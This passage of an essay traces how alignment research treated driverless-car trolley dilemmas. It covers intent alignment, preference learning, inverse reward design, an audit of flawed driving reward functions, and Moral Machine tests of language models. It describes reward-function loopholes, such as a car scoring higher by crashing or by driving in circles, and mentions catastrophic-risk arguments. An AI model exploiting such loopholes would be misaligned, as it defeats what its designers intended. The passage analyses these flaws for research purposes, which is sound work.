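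Suppose one owner wants her car to protect its passengers no matter who else is harmed, and another wants his to minimise deaths. If both cars were intent-aligned, they would behave differently in the same crash, and the definition gives no reason to prefer either. If an owner had never thought about this, an aligned car would have to guess, or ask beforehand if it judged the question important enough to interrupt the owner.

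Christiano excluded such questions because he thought they were much less urgent and expected them to need completely different methods. He did keep one question about values, which was how to define "what H wants" precisely enough to guide a machine. He considered that phrase even more problematic than "trying". His definition leaves open whether the operator wants the right thing and who the operator should be. The second omission is awkward for cars, because the pedestrian in front of the car isn't its operator, and a car could be fully aligned with its owner and still endanger everyone else on the road.

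### Preferences instead of ethics

Stuart Russell objected to building values into machines at all. In what he calls the standard model of AI, people give a machine a fixed objective and the machine achieves it. The objective can be wrong, as it was for King Midas, who got what he asked for and starved. In a 2020 podcast with Woodson, Russell said the standard model had caused little trouble until recently because machines had mostly been in laboratories, playing games such as chess, and had not been very clever. A chess program, for example, could not work out that it might win by bribing the referee.

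Gardels, who edits the magazine *Noema*, wrote that people have no universal agreement on values to give AI. Russell replied by pointing him to a passage in *Human Compatible*, Russell's 2019 book, and Gardels reprints it in *Human-Compatible AI*. In it, Russell wanted machines to learn to predict which life each person would prefer, and to treat those predictions as uncertain and incomplete. He called "putting in values" exactly the mistake to avoid, because values are so hard to get right and an error could be catastrophic. By "value" he meant roughly what economists mean by utility, a measure of how desirable anything is, from pizza to paradise.

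An invented example shows why the uncertainty matters. A household robot estimates that its plan has a 90 per cent chance of pleasing its owner, a benefit to her of 10 points, and a 10 per cent chance of being a disaster that harms her by 200 points.

1. If the robot acts on its best guess about her preferences, it goes ahead.
2. If it allows for its doubt, the plan is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 200 = −11 points, so doing nothing is better.
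3. If it asks her first, it costs her 1 point of annoyance, and the robot goes ahead only if she approves. That is worth 0.9 × 10 − 1 = 8 points, so the robot asks.

A driverless dilemma removes this option, because the car has no time to ask anyone. Russell did not think dilemmas mattered much for his purpose. They are dilemmas because there are good arguments on both sides, but "the survival of the human race is not a moral dilemma," he wrote. He thought machines could resolve most dilemmas wrongly without catastrophe for humanity.

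His comments on driving in the podcast are about reliability. Human drivers can handle unexpected situations, he argued, because they know what they want, which includes not killing people or running over dogs, and they know what the pedals do. A system that has only learned to copy drivers' responses has learned neither. He thought a car should look ahead as a chess program does and compare where its possible actions lead. But that comparison requires some measure of how bad each outcome is, which is the severity function that Goodall had found morally difficult in 2014.

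Russell's proposal is least complete where people's preferences conflict. In his reply to Gardels, he suggested that a simple utilitarian machine could maximise the sum of everyone's utilities. An action that affected only Americans would then reflect American preferences. An action that affected people with conflicting preferences would require trade-offs, whoever made the decision. He would also limit the weight of some preferences, such as a religious belief that requires killing someone. This is a moral theory that includes a right to life, and it needs a defence like any other moral theory.

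The procedure resembles the voting system of Noothigattu and colleagues, which also combined models of individual people. But in his 2015 grant, a year before the Moral Machine site opened, Russell had already proposed to infer preferences from behaviour.

### Two explicit dismissals

Simon Beard, a philosopher who studies existential risk at Cambridge, wrote in *The problem with the trolley problem*, a 2019 article for the news site Quartz, that the trolley problem had little to do with the ethics of AI, or even with driving. Philosophers use the case to ask whether intending a harm is worse than allowing it, he argued, and cars have no intentions. Like Goodall and Roff, he objected that the case leaves out uncertainty. The trolley driver is also not to blame for the failed brakes, but a car has to monitor its own condition, decide what risk of failure is acceptable, and know when to pull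 over and call for help.

The point about brakes is good, because the Moral Machine's scenarios leave out the decisions that might have prevented the emergency. The point about intentions is weaker. Foot eventually explained the tram driver's case by a duty not to injure people, which doesn't depend on what anyone intends. The people who program a car also have intentions, even if the car has none. Beard's view is also hard to combine with intent alignment, which depends on what a machine is trying to do. Christiano himself admitted that it was unclear how to apply words such as "intention" and "motive" to an AI system.

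Beard instead proposed using cars' ability to learn from mistakes to train them to behave in ways that society can endorse. He accepted that such systems can behave in unexpected ways, "both brilliant and bizarre", but alignment researchers saw that unexpected behaviour as the main problem.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, was blunter, calling trolley problems "not an interesting subproblem" in a 2022 list of reasons to expect advanced AI to kill everyone. He would consider alignment solved if anyone survived. He would accept a system that carried out one crucial engineering task with a less than 50 per cent chance of killing more than a billion people, and he didn't ask that it also argue well about dilemmas on which reasonable people disagree. He set the "standard" this low because he thought existing methods fell far short of even that.

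Trolley cases look trivial to anyone who shares Yudkowsky's estimate of the danger, but his remark gives little reason to ignore them if one expects AI systems to fail mostly in smaller ways. Christiano's definition and Russell's proposal don't depend on such a bleak estimate.

### The argument they shared

Although they differed over the danger, Christiano, Russell and Yudkowsky had compatible reasons for working on something else. Together, those reasons make an argument with five steps:

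1. A driverless dilemma describes two outcomes and asks which one the car should choose.
2. The answer is useful only if the car will do what its designers tell it, which the dilemma takes for granted.
3. Nobody knows how to ensure this for a very capable system. Its designers may write down the wrong objective, or it may learn to pursue something they didn't intend.
4. A system that reliably did what people wanted could follow either answer to the dilemma, and could switch if they changed their minds.
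5. A wrong answer costs lives in rare crashes, while a very capable system with the wrong goal might leave nobody able to correct it. Researchers should therefore first learn how to make the system do what people want.

The crashes in Tempe and San Francisco support the doubt about obedience, since even ordinary self-driving software did things its makers had not intended. The urgency of the work depends on how likely a catastrophe is, which these writers disputed. The argument's weakest assumption is that an aligned system could follow either answer to the dilemma. That may be false if the way people build the system limits the values they can give it.

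### Whether the values can wait

In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020), Iason Gabriel, a philosopher at DeepMind, used the name "simple thesis" for the assumption that researchers can solve the technical problem first and load whatever values they like later. He doubted that the two tasks were so independent.

He focused on reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible over time. This closely matches moral theories such as utilitarianism, in which people should produce as much good as possible. It fits less well with theories in which people have rights that nobody may override to produce more good overall. Designers can add constraints, but they must specify them fully in advance, and the system tends to follow them only approximately. Kantian theories are even harder to implement, because the system would have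 to understand what a reason for acting is and apply a hypothetical test to it.

In Keeling's example, a car can brake and let a motorcyclist slide into a crowd, or save the crowd by hitting and killing him. Suppose the designer tries to protect the motorcyclist's right not to be killed by penalizing the car ten times as heavily for causing a death as for allowing one. The car will then spare him if nine pedestrians are in danger but kill him if eleven are. A higher penalty only raises the number at which the car kills him. A designer who thinks no number would justify killing him needs a constraint on what the car may do, and can't get one by adjusting the penalty.

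Trolley cases can therefore help test whether a training method is as neutral about values as the simple thesis requires. This use is modest, and it doesn't require a survey of the public. Gabriel said only that his own point seemed possible given the methods of the time, and he still thought designers should aim for systems compatible with a wide range of values.

Gabriel did not think a machine could avoid the problem by learning from people. If it imitates a moral expert, someone has to choose the expert, and if it learns from a large body of behaviour, someone has to decide whose behaviour to include. Like Kim and colleagues, he argued that facts about what people choose cannot by themselves establish what a machine ought to do. His footnote to this argument cites the Moral Machine paper. The citation directly links the car debate to alignment research, but the link is slight, and it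 associates the survey with an approach he considered insufficient.

Gabriel also questioned other researchers' choice of targets. He distinguished a person's instructions, expressed intentions, revealed preferences, informed preferences, interests and moral values. A system that follows a person's intentions can still do damage, because those intentions may be misinformed or harmful. The preferences people reveal through their behaviour may be self-destructive or malicious, and people who have had few opportunities may have learned to want too little. Gabriel added that revealed preferences are hard to infer for situations people seldom face, such as emergencies. The same problem arises with car crashes, because researchers can't observe enough drivers choosing between two victims to learn what drivers prefer, so they have to ask people about imaginary cases.

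Gabriel wanted to find principles that people with different moral beliefs could accept as fair, rather than the true moral theory. One approach was to start from human rights, which people support for different reasons. Another was to combine people's views, for example by voting. A third was a thought experiment by the philosopher John Rawls, in which people choose principles without knowing what position in society they will occupy. The German ethics commission had reasoned similarly when it considered a program that reduces everyone's risk before anyone knows who the victims will be. Gabriel thought people in Rawls's thought experiment would probably want AI to be safe and might want it to benefit the worst-off. He concluded that alignment was a political problem, as Himmelreich had argued about the ethics of cars.

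Gabriel gives a good reason not to postpone every question about values, but a much weaker one for returning to the driverless dilemma. The decisions he wanted people to discuss, such as whose behaviour a system should learn from, come up long before any crash and affect everything the system does.

Some technical researchers accepted part of his criticism. *Alignment of Language Agents* (2021) agrees that the choice of target may affect which methods are feasible, because the relevant data vary in cost and reliability. It then explains why even the simplest case, a single human, is challenging. In *The Challenge of Value Alignment* (2021), Gabriel and Ghazavi observed that most technical discussion concerned one person and one agent, and called for serious thought about aligning AI with a whole society. A driverless-car dilemma always involves people whose interests conflict, so researchers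 who start with one person can work for a long time without facing one.

### Near-term and long-term camps

Other writers described a wider split in AI research between people concerned with existing systems and those concerned with much more powerful ones. Baum (2018), in *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence*, called the two groups "presentists" and "futurists". Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2019), in *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI*, described two seemingly separate communities. One worked on issues such as privacy and biased algorithms, and the other on risks from superhuman AI.

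Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh thought it was a mistake to see these concerns as disconnected. They argued that policies and collaborations that begin with present-day systems could affect what happens later, and that people working on those systems could benefit from the other group's forecasting. Their short article has 13 references, including the paper by Amodei and colleagues and the 2015 research priorities, but none on the ethics of self-driving cars.

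Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, did say where cars belonged. They listed self-driving car accidents as a typical near-term issue, beside privacy, biased algorithms and autonomous weapons, and cited the *Science* paper by Bonnefon and colleagues and an article by Goodall. But they thought that the labels "near-term" and "long-term" mixed up four different matters:

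- how advanced the AI systems are
- how soon their effects on society arrive
- how certain and well understood those effects are
- how extreme the effects might be

Confusing these had led researchers to talk past each other. The computer scientist Oren Etzioni had answered Bostrom's warnings with a survey in which experts did not expect superhuman AI soon. As Allan Dafoe and Russell replied, Bostrom's argument did not depend on superhuman AI arriving soon.

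Ordinary crashes fit the near-term description well, but the driverless dilemma does not. Critics doubted that such cases would ever matter in practice, which made the dilemma speculative even though the technology was already on the road. The harm in any one case was also limited to a few people. Researchers who preferred well-understood problems had better ones to study, such as biased algorithms, and those willing to study speculative risks often did so because the possible harm was enormous. Prunkl and Whittlestone suggested that this tension between more certain and more extreme risks might be a central cause of the divide.

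Some critics thought that worrying about superhuman AI was also a distraction from the harm existing systems were doing. Andrew Ng, a prominent machine learning researcher, compared the worry to worrying about overpopulation on Mars.

The divide over time horizons explains only part of why alignment researchers ignored the dilemma. Amodei and colleagues wrote about current machine learning and an office robot but, like Yudkowsky, they had no use for trolley cases. They wanted to know how to make a machine do what its designers meant, and surveys about whom a car should hit don't help answer that question.

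Later work suggests that the technical question continued to dominate. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (2025), a review of the literature, found that researchers had paid more attention to the technical side than to the choice of values, and warned that separating the two obscures how they interact. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) similarly objected that the usual description of alignment does not specify whose values an AI system should follow.

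## Driving as a test case for specifying goals, 2016 to 2023

Alignment researchers had little use for the driverless dilemma, but several continued to study driving. They asked how a person can tell a machine what good driving is, or how the machine can work it out. Driving suited the question because most people can recognise a bad manoeuvre, but few could write a reward function that rules it out.

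The work began with how self-driving cars treat other drivers. Their software traditionally predicted where other cars would go and kept out of their way, which made the cars drive defensively. In *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions* (2016), Dorsa Sadigh, Anca Dragan and two colleagues pointed out that other drivers also react to the car, so it can plan for their reactions. To predict those reactions, the researchers modelled a human driver as someone who plans to maximise a reward function, which left open the question of what people's reward functions contain.

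### Choosing between two drives

One way to learn what people want from a self-driving car is to watch them drive and infer what they are trying to achieve. In *Personalizing Autonomous Driving with Rich Human Guidance* (Basu, 2019), participants drove in a simulator and later compared three driving styles: their own, a more defensive one and a more aggressive one, without being told which was theirs. They tended to prefer a more defensive style than their own, and mistakenly thought it was their own. A car that copied their driving would therefore have tended to be more aggressive than they wanted.

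Asking people for scores has a different problem. *Batch-Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (2018), from Sadigh's ILIAD laboratory at Stanford, questions whether anyone could reliably rate a robot's movement from 0 to 10.

Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues (2017), in *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, asked for pairwise comparisons instead. A person looks at two simulated drives through the same traffic and picks the better one. The software describes each drive by a few features, such as speed and distance to other cars, and assumes that the person's reward is the sum of these features multiplied by unknown weights, w. It starts with a probability for every possible set of weights and revises it after each answer:

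$$p(w \mid \text{answer}) \propto p(\text{answer} \mid w)\,p(w)$$

$$p(\text{A chosen over B} \mid w) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-w\cdot(\phi(A)-\phi(B))}}$$

Here φ(A) and φ(B) are the features of the two drives. The second line allows for mistakes, since people usually choose the drive with the higher reward but are less consistent when the rewards are close. The voter models that Noothigattu and colleagues fitted to Moral Machine answers have almost the same form.

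Suppose that only three sets of weights are possible and that they start out equally probable. Drive A beats drive B by 3 points on speed but is 3 points worse on distance to other cars. The person chooses B, the slower drive, and then does the same for a second pair with the same differences:

| Possible person | Weight on speed | Weight on distance | Chance of choosing B | Probability after one answer | After two |
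| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cautious | 0.2 | 0.8 | 86% | 57% | 73% |
| Balanced | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 33% | 25% |
| Hurried | 0.8 | 0.2 | 14% | 9% | 2% |

Two answers nearly rule out the hurried person but don't settle the choice between the other two. The real method uses a continuous range of weights and more features, so it needs many more answers.

The software also chooses which pair of drives to present. For each possible pair, it calculates how much probability each answer would remove, then picks the pair whose less informative answer removes the most. In the example, either answer removes half. If drive A were faster and just as far from other cars, all three people would lean towards it, and the expected answer would remove only 21 per cent. Sadigh and colleagues found that their method approached the right reward function faster than methods that did not select their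 questions or did not construct new drives for them.

This way of choosing questions can favor ones whose answers provide no information. By the formula above, a choice between two identical drives also removes half the probability, because everyone would choose at random. *Asking Easy Questions* (2019) replaced the rule with one that picks the question expected to provide the most information. In simulations, the new rule led to faster learning and fewer wrong answers, and letting the simulated users answer "About Equal" reduced the errors further. Bigman and Gray made a similar change to the Moral Machine's questions when they let people choose equal treatment, but they wanted to find out what people thought rather than to speed up learning.

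### What ten people wanted from a car

In *Batch Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, Bıyık and Sadigh (2018) found that choosing a good question took 79 seconds in the driving simulator. They cut this to about five and a half seconds per question by generating ten at a time, but needed somewhat more questions.

They then had ten people answer 150 questions. The features were staying in lane, speed, a straight heading and avoiding collisions. About 70 answers were enough to produce driving they judged safe and sensible, in a scenario where the speed was fixed and the software only steered. Most participants' weights were very similar, as in the 2017 study.

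One person preferred hitting another car to leaving the road, and another regarded some collisions as near misses, acceptable if the car kept up its speed. Perhaps neither would want this outside a simulator. But a method that learns one user's preferences has no basis for rejecting these, and it leaves out the preferences of the people in the other cars. Christiano's definition of alignment has the same gap.

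*Learning from Richer Human Guidance* (2018) got around the problem by building its 7,000 questions from 19 reward functions that the researchers considered plausible. They had already thrown out others, including any that encouraged the car to crash, so users could choose how the car drove only within limits the researchers had set. This was sensible, but it meant that the most important judgment about harm did not come from the users' answers.

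Basu's thesis raises the further difficulty that preferences change during a drive. A passenger may want the car to let another vehicle merge, then grow frustrated with that vehicle's behaviour and want to overtake it. A model with one fixed set of weights treats the change as noise. Basu tried sequences of linked questions to capture both moods, but did not find significantly different weights for individual participants.

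### A written reward as evidence

Comparisons help when nobody has written a reward function. In *Inverse Reward Design* (2017), Hadfield-Menell, Milli, Abbeel, Russell and Dragan asked how literally a robot should take one that a designer has already written. They answered that a written reward is evidence about what the designer wants, and that the robot should interpret it in light of the situations the designer had in mind.

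They assumed that designers usually write rewards that work well in the training environment. If w* stands for the designer's true weights and w̃ for the written ones, the probability of writing w̃ is:

$$P(\tilde w \mid w^*) \propto e^{\beta\, w^* \cdot \tilde\phi}$$

Here φ̃ is the list of average features of the behaviour produced by the written reward in training, and β measures how good the designer is at writing rewards. The robot then infers the probable true weights from the written ones. If two possible sets of true weights would score the training behaviour equally well, the written reward gives no reason to choose between them.

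*Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, a follow-up, gives the example of a self-driving car whose designer has thought only about clear weather. With invented numbers, the reasoning goes like this:

1. The designer subtracts one point for each minute of travel and tests the car on dry roads. Ice never comes up, so the written reward gives it a weight of zero.
2. In winter the car can take an icy road for five minutes or a dry one for eight. Read literally, the reward gives −5 for the ice and −8 for the dry road, so the car takes the ice.
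3. Suppose the car considers three possible true weights for driving on ice: −10, 0 and +10. All of them fit the dry-road tests equally well, so they remain equally probable.
4. Averaging them changes nothing, because the average is zero and the ice still scores −5. If the car instead plans for the worst of the three, the ice scores −15 and the car takes the dry road.

So besides being uncertain, the robot has to be cautious about what it doesn't know, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues combined their inference with this kind of worst-case planning.

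"Inverse Reward Design" tested its method in a simple grid world where the designer rewarded a robot for reaching a target and preferred dirt to grass. The training maps had no lava, and the test maps were 5 per cent lava. A robot that took the reward literally often drove through the lava, while one that used the method mostly avoided it. The method also helped when the robot had no lava detector and had to work from raw sensor readings. It did less well when software first sorted every square into the terrain types the designer knew about, because the software could mistake a lava square for the target.

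The experiment used simulated designers, so it doesn't show whether real people make the kind of mistakes assumed in the model. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledged that a robot planning for the worst will avoid good surprises, such as a giant pot of gold, along with bad ones. They suggested having it ask the designer follow-up questions, an idea that *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) took up. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) let designers write a separate reward for each environment and combined these as several pieces of evidence, which made the designers' task easier and improved the results.

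### Eight checks on a reward function

These methods assumed that designers get rewards wrong. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, looked at how often this happened in research on cars. They worked at the engineering company Bosch, the University of Texas at Austin and Sony AI, and drew on the same discussion of misspecified objectives by Amodei and colleagues that Hadfield-Menell's group had used. They reviewed 19 papers that trained simulated or real cars by reinforcement learning, and proposed eight checks:

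| Check | Sign of trouble |
| --- | --- |
| Unsafe shaping | The function rewards a way of driving instead of its results |
| Order of preference | A drive that everyone considers worse gets the higher score |
| Tolerance of risk | The function implies a crash rate that people would not accept |
| Loopholes | A car can collect points by doing something nobody wanted, such as driving in circles |
| Missing outcomes | The function leaves out something that matters, such as passengers' comfort |
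| Redundant outcomes | The function counts the same harm twice, for example under both collisions and repair costs |
| Trial and error | Researchers adjust the rewards until their learning algorithm drives well |
| Incomplete description | The paper does not fully define the task, for example when a drive ends |

Failing one of the first four means that the function has a fault. The last four are warnings.

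Knox and colleagues were confident that 13 of the 19 papers rewarded heuristics (rules of thumb about how to drive) and not just outcomes. One paper gave points for overtaking, others penalised the car for straying from the centre of its lane, and one penalised it for having the turn signal on. Following such rules is often good driving, but a car trained hard enough on them will follow them even when it isn't. For example, a penalty for changing lanes discourages a car from moving away from someone who is driving erratically.

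For the second check, Knox and colleagues compared a car that crashes halfway to its destination with one that never leaves its parking space. Anyone would prefer the parked car. They could calculate both scores for nine papers, and in seven the crash scored higher. The best known of the seven was the 2017 paper that introduced CARLA, a widely used driving simulator. Under the assumptions Knox and colleagues made about a one-kilometre trip, its reward function gives 501 points for driving 500 metres and crashing, and none for staying parked. The function adds one point per metre of progress and subtracts 0.00002 points for total damage to the car.

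The remaining two papers passed that check, so Knox and colleagues asked how much risk their reward functions would accept. They looked for the success rate at which driving and staying parked have the same expected score:

$$G(\text{parked}) = p\,G(\text{success}) + (1-p)\,G(\text{crash})$$

Here G is the total score for a trip and p is the probability that it succeeds. One of the two papers, by Isele and colleagues (2018), trained a car to get through an intersection. Its reward function took off 0.01 points every fifth of a second and 10 points for a collision, and added 1 point for getting across. Knox and colleagues took the turn to be about 20 metres long and to last four seconds:

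1. A successful turn scores 1 − 0.2 = 0.8.
2. A crash halfway through scores −10 − 0.1 = −10.1.
3. A car that sits still until the 20-second time limit scores −1.
4. The equation is therefore −1 = 0.8p − 10.1(1 − p), which gives p = 0.83.

At this rate, the car completes about five turns for every crash. Five and a half turns come to roughly 110 metres, so the reward function favours driving as long as the car crashes less than once every 110 metres.

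Knox and colleagues compared these limits with police-reported crashes in the United States. Drivers aged 16 and 17 have the most crashes per kilometre, and alcohol above the legal limit raises the risk of a crash by a factor of about 37. The researchers combined these figures into a rough estimate of the crash rate for drunk teenagers. None of the nine reward functions required the car to be safer than a drunk teenager. The strictest, from the other paper that had passed the previous check, allowed about one crash per kilometre, some 2,000 times the drunk teenagers' rate. The seven that had failed that check set no limit, since they favoured driving even when a crash was certain.

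By Knox and colleagues' figures, drunk teenagers crash about once every 2,000 kilometres. For the intersection paper's limit to match even that rate, its collision penalty would have to rise from 10 points to about 180,000. That figure is somewhat too high, because turning at an intersection is riskier than most driving, but no plausible adjustment would bring the required penalty close to 10.

Low penalties have a practical use early in training, when a car crashes constantly and a realistic penalty could teach it never to move. Knox and colleagues replied that researchers could begin with software that already drives fairly well, or start with a small penalty and raise it to its true value as the car improves. A low penalty also does less harm in a simulator than it would on the road, and one of the seven papers was about a racing video game. The study is good evidence of careless habits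 among researchers, but it did not examine the software of companies such as Waymo.

All eight research teams that described their design process said they had adjusted the rewards by trial and error. Knox and colleagues had to write to researchers for missing details because only one of the ten papers they studied most closely had fully described its task.

### Putting a weight on harm

Knox and colleagues' remedy raises a question also raised in the trolley debate, how to weigh one harm against another. They suggested expressing everything in money, including the risk of death, which the US Department of Transportation valued at $11.6 million per statistical life in 2020. They also listed whose interests a reward function should reflect, from passengers and manufacturers to cyclists and nearby residents, but found no research on how to measure whether it does so.

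Even an outcome as simple as progress toward a destination is hard to value. If a reward function gives equal credit for every kilometre, a taxi that always stops halfway scores the same as one that cancels half its trips and completes the others, though Knox and colleagues would much rather use the second.

A reward function therefore can't avoid the trade-offs in a driverless dilemma. Any function that counts both time and collisions sets a rate of exchange between them, even if nobody chose it. The indifference check makes that rate visible so that people can argue about it.

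But the rate applies to every journey, while a driverless dilemma concerns a crash that may never happen. The outcomes are uncertain, and the question is how probable a crash has to be before the car should slow down or stay where it is. The researchers also questioned a premise of driverless dilemmas, that designers can state what they want. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assumed that the designer had probably left something out, and Knox and colleagues found that designers often had.

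The resemblance does not seem to come from direct influence. The papers by Bıyık and Sadigh, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, and Knox and colleagues cite earlier work on robots, inverse reinforcement learning and the psychology of choice, but nothing on the Moral Machine or the trolley problem. The two lines of research did share a funder, the Future of Life Institute, which helped pay for *Inverse Reward Design* and for Bıyık and Sadigh's study.

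### After the first studies

Inverse reward design was part of alignment research from the start. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues presented it as a contribution to the "value alignment problem", and their other funders included Open Philanthropy and Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI. In the same year, Christiano, Amodei and others separately developed a way of learning from comparisons, using people's choices to train neural networks. This approach later became RLHF for language models. Bıyık and Sadigh cited that work as a parallel approach and noted that it could require more questions.

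The driving simulator became a standard test for newer methods. *Information Directed Reward Learning for Reinforcement Learning* (2021) used it to show that a different way of choosing questions led to better driving with fewer questions. *Active Reward Learning from Online Preferences* (2023) had the software ask for preferences while the car drove along a crowded simulated highway, and let researchers balance the number of interruptions against the quality of the driving. Bıyık now works mainly on robots that handle objects, but he still publishes on the original question, including a 2026 paper with Yutai Zhou on learning rewards efficiently from preferences, listed in USC LIRA Lab's *Publications*.

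Researchers who wrote reward functions for cars by hand changed their approach less. Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner (2024), in *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, built on Knox and colleagues' work and found many of the same weaknesses. A dozen of the papers they reviewed used a fixed penalty for any collision, so a low-speed scrape could receive the same penalty as hitting a pedestrian at high speed. Nine left out comfort. Abouelazm and colleagues also warned that if the penalty for lost time grew large enough, a car stuck behind an obstacle might score better by driving into it than by waiting.

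## Driverless dilemmas as tests of language models, 2023 to 2026

The researchers who taught simulated cars from comparisons did not use the Moral Machine, but researchers who study language models, the software behind chatbots, applied it directly. A chatbot can read a description of a crash and pick an outcome, as visitors to the site did with pictures. It can do this thousands of times, which gives researchers enough answers to compare its preferences with people's.

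### From pictures to words

Kazuhiro Takemoto of the Kyushu Institute of Technology in Japan published an early version of the test in 2024, and later studies reused his method:

1. Software generates 10,000 scenarios by varying the Moral Machine's nine factors, and describes each one in words.
2. The model reads each scenario and chooses one of the two outcomes. Researchers set aside replies that refuse or don't clearly choose.
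3. From the other replies, they calculate the model's AMCE for each factor, which is the average change in the chance of being spared when that factor changes.
4. They measure how far the model's nine AMCEs are from those of the site's human users:

$$D = \sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{9} (m_i - h_i)^2}$$

Here m_i is the model's AMCE for one factor and h_i is the human AMCE for the same factor. If a model matched people on eight factors but its choices did not depend on age, its distance would be 0.49, the human AMCE for age. A program that chose at random would have nine AMCEs of zero and a distance of about 1.

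### Larger models and closer answers

Takemoto (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models*, ran the test on 75 configurations, counting different versions and modes of a model separately. They ranged from 270 million to about a trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. The distance from human answers fell as size (S) rose:

$$D \propto S^{-0.10}$$

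A tenfold increase in model size cuts the distance by about 21 per cent (a factor of 10^(−0.10), or 0.79), so halving it takes a model about a thousand times as large. In Takemoto's simplest statistical fit, the typical distance is about 1.4 at a billion parameters and 0.7 at a trillion. Small models were therefore usually further from people's preferences than coin flips would be, which can happen if a model's preferences are opposite to people's or much stronger.

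Model size explained half of the variation (R² = 0.50). Even after Takemoto allowed for the model's family and other factors, a typical model was about 20 per cent above or below the prediction, which is as large as the effect of a tenfold difference in size.

Models that write out extended reasoning before they answer gave answers closer to people's, mainly when the models were small. The estimated coefficients imply that reasoning narrows the gap by about 30 per cent at a billion parameters, 9 per cent at 100 billion and not at all at a trillion. Release date made no difference after accounting for size, but 95 per cent of the models came out in 2024 or 2025, too short a period to reveal a slow trend.

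It is unclear why larger models come closer. Takemoto argued that they could not have memorised the answers, because his software combined the factors in too many ways for the exact scenarios to appear in training data. But the *Nature* paper and the press reported that people favour the young, the many and humans over pets, and a model trained on those reports could apply the findings to scenarios it had never seen. Larger models generally retain more of their training data, so they might produce the same curve just by learning more about the survey.

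### Changing the language, the role and the instructions

Several studies tested whether a model gives the same answers when something other than the dilemma changes. In *Language Model Alignment in Multilingual Trolley Problems* (2024), Zhijing Jin and colleagues gave 19 models scenarios based on the Moral Machine in 112 languages. *Pull or Not to Pull?* (Ding, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) summarises the results as "alignment drift and ethical inconsistencies", and adds that translation limited Jin's study, especially in languages with few written resources. If a model answers differently in two languages, its preferences may differ between them, or the translation may have slightly changed the dilemma.

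In *Exploring Persona-Dependent LLM Alignment for the Moral Machine Experiment*, Kim, Kwon and colleagues (2025) used one language and assigned personas to GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2. They wrote 14 personas in seven contrasting pairs, such as a man and a woman or a conservative and a progressive, and compared the models' answers under each pair with those of the matching groups of Moral Machine users.

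Age and gender made the most difference to people's answers, and conservatives and progressives answered much alike. But political personas had an especially large effect on the models' answers. GPT-4o's conservative and progressive personas were 0.48 apart on the distance measure, and the progressive persona reversed the model's usual preference for people of higher status.

When given personas, the models exaggerated a difference that barely existed among the real users, which is a reason for caution about using models to stand in for groups of people. Some change was appropriate, since a model told to play a progressive should answer some scenarios differently. The results for Llama 2 deserve less weight because it gave usable answers to only 6 per cent of the scenarios when playing a very religious person and 7 per cent when playing a conservative.

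Ding and colleagues compared 14 models with public votes on *Absurd Trolley Problems*, an online collection in which, for example, saving five people destroys the Mona Lisa. They put 27 cases to each model under ten different instructions, for 3,780 answers in all. One instruction gave no moral guidance, and the other nine told the model to follow a particular outlook. The models also had to explain each answer, and the researchers counted how often the explanation contradicted it. Seven of the ten instructions show the range:

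| Outlook the model was told to follow | Pulled the lever | Explanation contradicted the answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Utilitarianism | 82% | 5% |
| Virtue ethics | 80% | 5% |
| None | 66% | 8% |
| Deontology (ethics based on duties) | 63% | 14% |
| Safety first | 44% | 7% |
| Obeying the law | 37% | 7% |
| Loyalty to family | 31% | 9% |

Without guidance, even the two models closest to the public agreed with the majority in only 16 of the 27 cases (59 per cent). Coin flips would match the majority in at least 16 cases more than one time in five.

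The disagreements with the public are more informative than the total score. Every model pulled the lever when doing so would kill "you", though a chatbot gives up nothing by making that choice. In the paper's table of votes, only 38 per cent of the public did the same, but the paper's text puts public support for self-sacrifice at 82 per cent. Until someone resolves that contradiction, the scores against public opinion are in doubt. The instructions had a large effect, which doesn't depend on the votes.

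### A test without right answers

Travis LaCroix, a philosopher at Dalhousie University, had objected to such tests in 2022, before anyone gave them to chatbots. He argued in *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines* that using dilemmas as benchmarks is a category mistake. A benchmark needs questions and a way to score the answers. Image recognition can be scored because there is a fact about whether a photograph shows a cat, but dilemmas are designed to have no agreed answer. Philosophers change the details of a dilemma until people's judgments change, then look for an explanation, as Foot did with the judge and the tram driver, and an explanation of that kind can't be used to score a machine's answers.

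On this view, a score on the Moral Machine measures agreement with average opinion. Anyone who calls it a measure of ethics infers what is right from what people prefer, the same inference that Kim, Hooker and Donaldson had rejected in the voting system.

LaCroix considered the reply that, if there are no moral facts, what the public accepts may be the closest thing to ethics that anyone can measure. He granted this, but his complaint was that researchers measured opinion and presented it as ethics. He worried especially that companies might one day advertise a car as ethical because it scored well.

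Takemoto defends the tests differently. He argues that tests with correct answers suit settled moral rules, but that where reasonable people disagree, researchers can compare a model's pattern of preferences with the human one without needing a correct answer. This meets LaCroix's objection as long as everyone reads the score as closeness to a survey. Takemoto says in his limitations section that he is not measuring a universal standard, but elsewhere he writes of "moral judgment quality" and recommends larger models or extended reasoning where ethical failures would be serious. LaCroix warned against this shift from measuring agreement with people to judging moral quality.

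The comparison also loses much of the disagreement it is meant to take into account, because an AMCE is only an average. It is not obvious, though, that a single machine should reproduce a population's disagreement. On age, the measure would rank a program that used a weighted coin to spare the young three times in four above a program that obeyed German law. The first would match people almost perfectly, while the second would ignore age and so be at least 0.49 away from them.

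A fuller analysis would compare, for each case, the share of people who chose an option with the probability that the model chooses it. Ding and colleagues used a measure of this kind, but they collected only one answer from each model for each case and instruction, which isn't enough to estimate a probability.

### Exchange rates between lives

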